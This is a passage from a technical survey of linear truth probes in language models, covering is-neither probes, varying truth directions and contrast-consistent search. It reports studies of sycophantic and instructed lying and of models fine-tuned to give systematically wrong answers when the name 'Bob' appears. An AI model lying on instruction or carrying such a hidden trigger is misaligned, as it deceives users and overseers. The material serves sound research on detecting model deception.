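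*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) provides separate evidence that models have a signal of this kind. It used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as the sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned collection. In Google's Gemma models, it found features that respond almost only to names the model knows, and others that respond almost only to names it doesn't know. These features appear at the last token of the name, which can come before any claim about the person or thing named.

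The features also affect what the model writes. Increasing the known-entity feature while asking about a made-up athlete made the model more likely to invent an answer. So this signal is more than a by-product of odd spelling, and an is-neither probe could easily pick it up. But a model can recognize a name without having any basis for judging a claim about it. For example, any large model has seen the name "Riga", but none could judge whether "Riga has an even number of trees" is true.

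A small model has surely not learned what every drug in a specialist database is for, so many statements about real medicines should count as neither by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition. Yet sAwMIL labeled at most 2% of them as neither in any of the 16 models. It more often abstained or labeled true statements false and false ones true, the latter usually for around 10% of the statements. In the chat version of Gemma-7B, it abstained on 35% of the true statements and labeled only 1% of them as neither.

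One would expect this from a detector for invented names, but the training labels could also explain it. The database marks obscure facts about real medicines as true or false, so the probe learned not to label them "neither", whatever the model's activations contained. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad still partly rely on the second assumption they criticise, because they replaced the labels for invented names but took all the others from reference works.

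One result counts against the simplest version of the strange-name explanation. In the displayed examples from Llama-3-8B, the is-neither detector responds where the claim is completed but not at earlier tokens, so an invented name at the start of the sentence doesn't seem to be enough to trigger it. However, the token that completes the claim belongs to a second invented name, and the detector was explicitly trained to ignore the first. A rule such as "an unfamiliar name in the position of the answer" would fit the examples just as well.

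Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented names are only a stand-in for missing knowledge and need further validation. They suggest using facts from after a model's training data ends, or texts that reflect human uncertainty.

Both authors also contributed to a follow-up, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025). The study trains a linear probe to separate true statements from all others, then measures how far the probe's boundary moves when the definition of truth changes. This shows how much a probe depends on the choice of labels, but a moving boundary wouldn't by itself be evidence against a single axis. In the illustration with h = 2, the probe's direction is (2, 0) if "not true" covers only false statements. Adding an equally weighted group of statements that are neither true nor false changes it to (1.5, −1),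 a turn of about 34 degrees, while the model's truth axis stays the same.

A more direct test would separate invented names from missing knowledge. "The city of Staakess is located in Latvia" has one invented name and one real one, a mixture that none of the three datasets includes. Herrmann and Levinstein's sentence about the Milky Way having an even number of stars has no unfamiliar words. If an is-neither probe trained on invented cities also classified sentences like that as neither, it would be much harder to dismiss as a detector of strange names.

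## The view that truth directions vary with subject and context

According to the varying-directions view, a model has many truth directions, and the one a probe finds depends on the material used to train the probe. The main evidence is that probes that score nearly perfectly on one kind of material often fail on another. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the direction that separates true statements from false ones, and a change of subject, task or instructions might alter that direction too.

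### Seven tasks and seven probes

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of seven question-answering tasks in general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Their main model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Each probe used the activation at the end of the model's own answer to predict whether that answer was correct.

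The probes transferred between similar tasks but usually did badly on different ones. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, although TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions, reached more than 0.7. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only a few of the numbers in each activation. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes had less than 15% of those numbers in common. This may exaggerate the difference between tasks, because when several numbers contain the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep only one, which can vary by task.

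Even a probe trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted combination of the six individual directions also did much worse, as did a more complex probe made of 16 small neural networks.

The labels could explain part of this. They record whether the model answered correctly, so a probe can succeed by detecting hard questions, and what makes a question hard differs between biology and arithmetic. Relying on such cues would hurt transfer even if the model had a single truth axis.

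### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of material on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including five types of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as "99 < 100"
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, where the model calls an action wrong or not wrong

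They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they first recorded the model's answer to a science question, say A. They then asked the question again, adding a short biography of an expert user who favoured D. If the model switched to D, they counted the new answer as a lie. In the matching honest case, the user favoured A and the model kept its answer.

For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues prompt the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user therefore expects falsehoods, so the researchers label false statements as honest and true statements as lies.

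Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes for the five types of truth also transferred well to one another. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth, well below chance. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

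Wording may partly explain the good transfer between types. Ying and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write true claims for four of the types and then make them false, sometimes by adding "not", so in those datasets "not" is probably a clue that a statement is false. To reduce this risk, they also made claims false in other ways, such as changing quantities or names, but they acknowledge that the generated data may still contain such clues.

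### What the inverted labels do

The reversed labels make the result for expectation-inverted lies harder to interpret. A probe that tracked only literal truth would score 0 on them, because every true statement is labeled "lie". A score near 0.5 means the probe tracks neither literal truth nor honesty consistently in this setting.

One possible explanation uses the same algebra as the polarity view. Suppose a statement's literal truth adds a or −a to the first number of an activation, and its fit with what the user expects adds b or −b to the second.

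| Setting | Statement | Activation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | True | (a, b) | Honest |
| Ordinary | False | (−a, −b) | Lie |
| Pretending to be dishonest | True | (a, −b) | Lie |
| Pretending to be dishonest | False | (−a, b) | Honest |

The difference of averages is (2a, 2b) in the ordinary setting. Along this direction, an honest statement in the inverted setting scores 2(b² − a²), which is zero when the two signals are equally strong and negative when literal truth is stronger. Joint training on equal numbers of all four kinds of statement gives (0, 2b), which classifies every statement correctly and has no literal-truth component.

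Ying and colleagues call the jointly trained direction a domain-general truth direction. But any probe that succeeds on these labels must give a false statement a high score in one setting and a low score in another, so "honesty direction" would be a more accurate name, or "a direction for what the prompt calls for". Their result shows that literal truth and honesty can be separated, but it doesn't show that truth and falsehood are separate features.

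### When a general direction stays hidden

Ying and colleagues reply that a probe's failure to transfer between domains doesn't rule out a general truth direction. A probe trained on one domain may combine the general direction with a domain-specific one, which makes the probe perform poorly on other domains.

This is a good reply, but successful joint training doesn't prove it right. Here are two imaginary models, with false answers at the opposite points to the true ones:

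| | True trivia answers | True arithmetic answers | Jointly trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared truth feature, plus one that flips between tasks | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| A separate truth feature for each task | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In both models, each probe is perfect on its own task, gives every answer in the other task a score of 0, and is perpendicular to the other probe. A single probe trained on both tasks also succeeds in both models. Apart from scale, the two models have the same geometry, rotated by 45 degrees, so an experiment that only fits linear probes to these two tasks cannot distinguish them.

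A third task could show whether trivia and arithmetic share a general truth feature. If they do, a direction trained jointly on both should also work in biology; otherwise, it should score biology answers at about 0. Azizian and colleagues' tests on left-out tasks are therefore more informative than joint training on every task. Their results count against a strong general direction, at least for whether a model's own answers are correct. Liu and colleagues' probes, trained on 41 datasets, did better than chance on unfamiliar tasks but were far from perfect, which suggests that a shared component exists but is often weak.

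Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on all seven tasks, and it performed only slightly worse than the task-specific probes. The sum of the seven task-specific probes worked about as well. They take this as a sign that the directions are perpendicular and don't interfere. However, directions that point roughly the same way would also add up without interference. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction may be just a sum of specific ones.

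### A cosine weighted by the data

Much of the evidence for separate directions consists of low cosine similarities between probes. Ying and colleagues distrust this measure because a probe's weights on nearly constant dimensions have little effect on its scores but can largely determine the angle between it and another probe.

Their alternative is a Mahalanobis cosine, which weights directions by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

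cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

For example, the directions u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100 in the test data, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83. Probes along these two directions then give similar scores because both depend mostly on the first coordinate.

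In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine explained between 1% and 55%. Azizian and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.59 between ordinary cosine and transfer, which means it explained about 35% of the variation.

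The 98% figure is less surprising than it sounds, because uᵀΣv is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the weighted cosine the correlation between those scores. If one probe is nearly perfect on a domain and another gives closely correlated scores there, the other must do well too. The weighted cosine is a better measure of whether two probes agree on some material, but it is close to a restatement of the transfer result rather than an independent explanation of it.

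Nearly perpendicular probes can have a lot in common. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that the ordinary cosine between their directions for general science and biology questions in Qwen-2.5-1.5B was below 0.16. Yet choosing biology answers with the science direction was about 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing by the model's own probabilities. The biology direction gave no improvement, possibly because Armstrong and colleagues estimated it from very few examples. Random error from so little data would also push the cosine towards zero.

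### Removing one type of truth

Ying and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they erased truth in one domain at a time and trained new probes on the edited activations to look for it in the others. They did the erasing with LEACE, which changes activations as little as possible while making one label unreadable to any linear probe.

Erasing the truth direction for one type of statement reduced performance on that type to chance, but new probes for the other types remained nearly perfect on their own material. If there were only one truth axis, erasing it for definitional statements should have erased it for fictional ones too. Some of the new probes still transferred to certain other types but failed on the rest. Ying and colleagues conclude that some directions are of intermediate generality, shared by several types of truth but not all.

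To isolate the most specific directions, they used a two-stage procedure.

1. Train a probe on all the domains, remove its direction from the activations, and repeat. Then do the same for smaller groups of domains.
2. Train probes on one domain at a time, using what is left.

The directions from the second stage performed well in their own domain but close to chance in most others. This result is the best evidence that a model's activations contain domain-specific information about the labels, which an ordinary transfer test can miss completely.

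This is weaker evidence that each domain has its own truth feature. A quirk of one dataset's wording could also produce a direction that separates true from false only in that dataset. A new probe can also succeed after erasure by using a very small remaining difference. Suppose the averages for true and false statements differ by (1, 0) in one domain and by (1, 0.1) in another. Erasing the first coordinate leaves a difference of only 0.1 in the second domain. If activations otherwise vary by just 0.01 along the second coordinate, a new probe still classifies everything correctly, although about 99% of the squared difference is gone. Nearly perfect scores after erasure therefore show that the domains' truth directions aren't exactly the same, but not that they are very different.

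### Base and chat models

Ying and colleagues also compared base models with chat models, which have had further training as assistants. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on other types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. The directions for sycophancy and for other types of truth were less similar in the chat models.

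The result seems to differ for simple facts, since probes for city statements worked equally well before and after this kind of training in Mistral-7B. Further training may barely change the direction for simple facts while moving the direction for answers that defer to a user.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. So far they have shown only that the two changes occur together. In the Qwen models, the difference appeared only when they restricted the size of the probe's weights more strongly.

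### Asking the model to judge

The truth direction can change with the text around a statement. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions with and without these additions were nearly perpendicular in the early and middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But different ways of asking the model to judge a statement gave very similar directions.

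Control experiments suggest that the shift in direction comes mainly from the cue "Answer:" rather than the question. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped the cue, the direction was close to the one for plain statements. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. A meaningless opening such as "Green table running bright", with the cue still at the end, also shifted the direction, though less than a request to judge did. At the cue, the model has finished reading the statement and is about to answer, so the different directions may reflect two stages of processing rather than two notions of truth.

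Asking for a judgement also made some directions more general. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts when the prompt didn't ask for a judgement, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 when it did. This would make sense if the model calculates different kinds of answer in different ways and then represents the verdict in a common form when asked for one.

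### Counting and longer sums

Harder statements cause probe failures that no request in the prompt fixes. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that exactly two cities in a list are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities was almost perfect on lists of that length but had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82 on lists of five, so the activations contained usable information that the first probe missed.

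The difficulty began with lists of three cities. With two, a model can check whether both are in the country, but with three it has to count. The share of variation in activations explained by the truth direction also fell, from 17% for simple city statements to about 1% for lists of five.

Arithmetic needs a different explanation. When the model was asked to judge correctness, even a probe trained on sums with three operations had an AUROC of only 0.59 on sums of the same kind. The model may not have worked out these answers by the token the probe reads, or may not represent them linearly, so the failure of other probes to transfer to these sums is weak evidence that their truth direction is different.

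### Unfamiliar wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoided the transfer problem by training new probes on altered text. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged the words in sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated sentences into French and Spanish. If the model represented the same truths in a new direction, the new probes could find that direction.

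They usually did worse than the original probes. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC on the plainest dataset started at 0.96 or more and fell as the model assigned the text lower probability. Translation reduced performance more than its effect on probability would suggest. Among the models tested with a small neural-network probe, the decline was steepest in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest. This fits poorly with the idea that larger models have more abstract representations of truth, although larger models gave slightly more robust results when asked directly.

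The alterations weaken the separation between true and false statements, which is different from changing its direction. Some weakening is unavoidable, because a typo in "Riga" can hide which city the sentence is about. But the scores fell about as steeply even when Haller and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

Negation was an exception, since neural-network probes trained on negated statements did as well as those trained on the originals. Haller and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier failures came from the trained probes, not from the model's representations. This supports Ying and colleagues' reply, at least for negation.

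### Instructions to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether statements were true under an honest instruction, a deceptive instruction, or neither. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true answer for 10% of simple affirmative statements under the deceptive instruction, compared with 97% under the honest one. Mistral-7B still gave the true answer 92% of the time when told to deceive.

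In Llama and Gemma, probes could predict the instructed answer in all three conditions. This doesn't show whether the truth direction flipped, because Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each condition, and the instructed answer in the deceptive condition is the opposite of the truth. If the activations still encoded literal truth in exactly the same way, a probe trained on the reversed labels would learn the honest-condition probe's direction with its sign reversed and work just as well. Applying the honest-condition probe to the deceptive condition without retraining would show whether the direction flipped.

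Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break activations into simpler features. The average features under deceptive and honest instructions differed most around layers 10 to 16 of Llama's 32, while those under honest and neutral instructions stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The shift under deceptive instructions shows that the instruction affects the model's activations, but it doesn't show that the truth axis rotates, because the averages combine true and false statements. If a deceptive instruction added the same vector to every activation, the averages would move while the difference between true and false statements stayed the same.

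### Premises and background text

A truth axis should respond to context when new information changes which statements are likely to be true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this by placing premises before a claim. For example, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere helps settle whether its shortest days are in December or June.

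The table shows the average probabilities that two logistic regression probes gave to claims in Llama-2-7B. One probe was trained without premises and the other with them.

| Situation | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Premises support the claim | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Prompt calls the supporting premises incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| No premises | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Premises contradict the claim | 0.24 | 0.10 |

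These shifts are along a fixed direction, so they are compatible with a single axis. But irrelevant text also moved the scores. For the probe trained without premises, random characters in place of the premises shifted the score about as much, on average, as the real premises did, and unrelated premises shifted it about 90% as much. For the probe trained with premises, both kinds of irrelevant text had between 50% and 60% of the effect of the real premises. Real premises moved the average score in the right direction, but a shift in a single score could easily be noise.

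Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, looked for changes in the direction itself. They told four models to support or refute a statement, with and without background text. They called whichever response matched the facts true and the other false, and defined a truth vector as

v = (activation before the true response) − (activation before the false response)

They then measured how background text changed the angle and length of v.

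In the early layers, the vectors with and without background text were nearly perpendicular. The angle between them became much smaller in the middle layers, around layer 15 in the larger models and layers 20 to 25 in the smaller ones. After that it levelled off or grew again. Text that contradicted what the model had learned produced a larger angle than text that agreed with it. Background text often lengthened the vector, but not always. In the final layer, Adarsh and colleagues' measure of relative size ranged from 0.85 to 1.34, where 1 means no change.

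Irrelevant text also rotated the vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, contradictory text rotated them 13 to 22 degrees more than various kinds of irrelevant text did, but only about 1 to 7 degrees more for a set of geographical claims. In the smaller models, relevant text often rotated the vectors less than irrelevant text did and tended to lengthen them more.

However, these measurements may be weak evidence about how models represent truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement changes v to −v both with and without background text, so the angle and relative length stay the same. The results could therefore reflect how a model represents the instruction to support or refute a statement, regardless of which response is correct.

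### A moving axis is still one axis

It is easy to confuse the claim that a truth axis moves with the claim that truth and falsehood are separate features. In a given context c, a moving axis puts activations at roughly

m_c + d_c for true statements

m_c − d_c for false statements

where m_c is the average for that context and d_c points towards truth. The direction d_c can rotate, lengthen or shrink as the context changes, and a model could have a different one for every subject. Within each context, though, moving towards "true" still means moving away from "false" by the same amount.

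Most of the evidence for varying directions concerns changes in m_c or d_c. Separate features would require something else, such as a statement that gains support without losing any of the evidence against it. Two-label probes can't reveal this, however many subjects they cover. Schouten and colleagues even built the opposition into their scores. They computed a claim's probability as

½(1 + p(claim called correct) − p(claim called incorrect))

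Swapping "correct" and "incorrect" always gives one minus the original value, so any evidence that a model supported both answers, or neither, would cancel out.

Background text that contradicts a model's stored knowledge would be a good test for separate features. The model might have support for a statement from its training and evidence against it from the prompt. Separate features could represent both strongly at once, whereas on a single axis they would have to offset each other, and the result could look the same as having no evidence.

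## Must a statement and its negation get probabilities that sum to one?

Some probes are designed on the assumption that more support for a statement always means less support for its negation, so they couldn't reveal separate features for truth and falsehood even if a model had them. The best-known example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS uses no truth labels because it is meant to find what a model represents as true even when the model's output is false and no human knows the right answer.

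### How contrast-consistent search works

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Is Riga in Latvia? Yes" and "Is Riga in Latvia? No".
2. Record the activation at the last token of each text, x⁺ for "Yes" and x⁻ for "No".
3. Subtract the average of all the x⁺ from each x⁺, and the average of all the x⁻ from each x⁻. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word ends the text.
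4. Train a probe, p(x) = sigmoid(θ·x + b), to make the sum of two losses as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

   consistency loss = (p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)²

   confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

5. Combine the two outputs into one score, p(yes) = ½(p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)), and answer "yes" if it exceeds 0.5.

The confidence loss is needed because a probe that gave 0.5 to every statement would be perfectly consistent. The method also doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so they used the labels for that one decision.

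CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, across five models and ten datasets that included film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. The models' own answers scored 67.2% after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and logistic regression trained with labels scored 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%. Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the added questions had correct answers, so the unusual prompt may have lowered accuracy, rather than the errors in it. This weakens the result as evidence that CCS can separate what a model has learned from what it writes.

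### Why the method can only find one axis

The consistency loss is zero when p(x⁺) = 1 − p(x⁻). Since 1 − sigmoid(z) = sigmoid(−z), a linear probe without the bias term b then has to satisfy

θ·x⁺ = −θ·x⁻

as Schouten and Bloem (2025) show in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. Adding a bias term doesn't change this. The condition becomes θ·x⁺ + θ·x⁻ = −2b for every pair, but step 3 made the averages of x⁺ and x⁻ zero, so averaging over all the pairs gives 0 = −2b.

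A perfectly consistent probe therefore gives the two statements in each pair the scores s and −s. CCS assumes a single axis, so finding one with CCS is no evidence that the model has one.

A trained CCS probe is only roughly consistent, so its scores for the two answers may not sum to zero. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that the final answer depends only on whether θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive. For example, one pair might have scores of 5 and 3, so that both answers look true, and another might have −3 and −5, so that both look false. CCS gives both pairs the same p(yes), about 0.52. If a model had evidence for both answers or for neither, the sum θ·(x⁺ + x⁻) would reflect it, but CCS trains this sum toward zero and doesn't use it in the final answer.

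### Two principles in one equation

The requirement that the probabilities sum to one combines two principles of classical logic:

- Non-contradiction: a statement and its negation are not both true, so their probabilities sum to at most one.
- Excluded middle: at least one of them is true, so their probabilities sum to at least one.

One can accept the first without the second. Suppose a probe reads the question "Is the city of Staakess in Marbate?", where both names are invented, and gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No". That would be a sensible way to register that the model has little support for either answer. But the consistency loss is (0.2 + 0.1 − 1)² = 0.49 and the confidence loss is 0.1² = 0.01. Here is how that compares with other possible outputs:

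| "Yes" | "No" | Natural reading | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Little support for either | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Evenly balanced | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Confident yes | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Confident no | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Strong support for both | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

A confident verdict has by far the lowest total loss, whichever way it goes. A single question about Staakess would hardly affect training, because the same probe is used for every question. But with many such questions, training favours any direction that splits them confidently, whatever that direction represents.

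Burns and colleagues suggest reading the confidence loss as the law of excluded middle. The formula doesn't support this, because a probe that gave 0 to both answers would violate excluded middle and still have a confidence loss of 0. The confidence loss penalises high scores for both answers, which is closer to non-contradiction. The consistency loss discourages violations of excluded middle, because it penalises sums below one as heavily as sums above it.

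Burns and colleagues designed CCS for questions with clear-cut answers and left other questions to future work. But a model can fail to encode a clear-cut answer to a question that has one, and a researcher without labels may not know for which questions this happens.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a related problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* by mixing solutions to school maths problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed truth value. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. On Llama-3.1-70B, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. But the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variance in scores for CCS and every other method that didn't use labels from the mixed dataset. Equal confidence on both kinds of material would give 50%.

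This is expected given the losses, but they can't be the only cause, because a probe trained with labels on number comparisons was overconfident too. A model has also learned a lot about politics, so these statements differ from ones about invented cities.

### Any feature can satisfy the losses

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent across negation. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the losses can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions.

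To prove this, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two outputs always sum to one, and the smaller is always 0, so both losses are 0. The final score is h, so the probe's answer depends only on whether the question has an even number of letters.

A second theorem starts from any existing probe and any list of answers one would like it to give. Wherever the probe disagrees with the list, replace both of its outputs by one minus their value, say 0.9 and 0.2 by 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays the same. So does the confidence loss, once it also counts closeness to 1:

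min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻))²

Farquhar and colleagues prefer this version because the original favours low outputs. If a probe gave every text the same output, the original losses would be smallest at an output of 0.4 instead of symmetric around 0.5. The Staakess example still has a loss of 0.50 under this version.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them or that a linear probe could express them. For example, a model is unlikely to have a prominent direction for whether the number of letters is even. Experiments are needed to determine whether CCS picks up other features in practice.

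### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each contrast pair consisted of two copies of the same review, one labelled "positive" and the other "negative". They then added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

CCS classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced its accuracy to 50%. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting points, instead sorted the reviews perfectly by "Banana" and "Shed". Two simpler methods that look for the largest differences between the paired activations also sorted the reviews by the extra words. Logistic regression trained on sentiment labels still worked, so the activations still contained the sentiment.

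Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that CCS could use a word that appears in both halves of a pair because models may represent combinations of features as separate directions. Let a be 1 for the label "positive" and −1 for "negative", w be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and r be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The label is correct when ar = 1.

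| Signal in the activation | Changes sign within a pair? | Average within each half | Can CCS use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (label) | Yes | 1 or −1 | No, step 3 removes it |
| w (added word) | No | 0 | No, both texts get the same score |
| aw (label combined with word) | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| ar (label is correct) | Yes | 0 | Yes |

CCS can't tell the last two signals apart, and the confidence loss favours the stronger one.

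In their next, more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, and the methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model further trained to follow instructions, showed a clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the probe need not represent what Alice believes. It may only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice.

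In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives a wrong answer whenever a text is about a company, but it never stated her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, while performing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly still gave correct answers.

Farquhar and colleagues expect similar problems for methods that add further consistency requirements. A model that predicts text well probably represents the beliefs of many people and groups, and each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

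### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues propose a fix called cluster normalisation. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels a, aw and ar and leaves w. They then group pairs with similar averages and apply step 3 separately to each group. In the "Banana" group w is always 1, so aw equals a and the subtraction removes it. The subtraction doesn't remove ar, the signal for a correct label, because ar still varies within the group.

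These are their average accuracies on Mistral-7B. The last two rows use statements designed to test common misconceptions, and the "professor" prompt describes a careful expert who avoids myths.

| Test | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
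| Misconceptions, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Misconceptions, "professor" prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The repair works well against an added distraction but doesn't make CCS less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Laurito and colleagues also found that distractions had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. In three models, they couldn't reproduce the result about Alice and companies at all, so CCS's vulnerability to distraction evidently depends on the model.

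The repair also assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about truth, which may be reasonable for "Yes" and "No" answers but is risky for pairs that differ by a "not". In the formula of Bürger and colleagues, "Riga is in Latvia" has the truth component t_G + t_P and "Riga is not in Latvia" has −t_G + t_P, so their average is t_P. For "Riga is in Estonia" and its negation, the average is −t_P. Clustering could therefore separate the pairs whose affirmative statement is true from those whose affirmative statement is false, and normalising within each group would then remove all the information about truth.

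Ordinary normalisation has a similar weakness when one answer is nearly always right. If "Yes" is correct for every training question, truth is constant within each half, so step 3 subtracts it. Canavan and colleagues saw the expected drop in performance when they trained CCS only on correct maths solutions. But CCS did as well as usual, or better, when all the training solutions were incorrect. The subtraction alone doesn't explain this result. Perhaps wrong solutions vary more in how clearly wrong they are.

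They also found that stronger distractions affected accuracy more. On Llama-3.1-8B, a note that a character agreed with a solution cut most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed it by less than five, and a change of tense by less than two.

### Which part of the objective does the work

CCS does not seem to rely on consistency across negation to identify truth. Schouten and Bloem tested each of its two losses alone on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets on which CCS normally does well. Accuracy was still between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, but between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss.

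They attribute this to a flaw in the consistency loss. Along a direction in which activations hardly vary, every score is close to 0 and every probability close to 0.5, so each pair trivially sums to about one. The confidence loss counters this by favouring directions with large variation. Schouten and Bloem argue that the sum of the two scores should be small relative to their size. One version of their method looks for the direction θ that makes the product of the two scores, (θ·x⁺)(θ·x⁻), most negative on average. A pair with scores 3 and −3 contributes −9, while a pair with 0.01 and −0.01 contributes almost nothing.

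This version has an exact solution, so its results don't depend on a random starting point. It performs about as well as CCS and also gives a ranked list of further directions. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

Fry and colleagues tested a similar objective, in which λ sets the balance between making the sums small and the differences large:

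λ · (average squared sum of the two scores) − (1 − λ) · (average squared difference)

Fry and colleagues' method reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for a method that only looks for large differences. However, they used labels to choose λ, so the comparison with CCS isn't quite fair. They conclude that the contrast pairs matter more than the exact formula. Burns and colleagues' own results also suggest this, since a method that ignored consistency scored 70.1% in their tests, almost as much as CCS.

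Fry and colleagues also advise against treating the outputs as probabilities. On one set of reading questions, CCS gave more confident outputs on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input, than on activations from its decoder, which writes the answer. But its accuracy was 52% on the encoder and 98% on the decoder.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

The experiments with Alice show that CCS can follow a character's opinion when it varies from question to question. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) test whether a probe still tracks the truth when the model answers wrongly. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. On addition problems, for instance, a model learned to accept sums whose first digit was one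 too high.

They trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. A probe trained on Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts had an AUROC of 0.87. They report how much of this gap each probe closed.

| Probe | Share of the gap closed | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|
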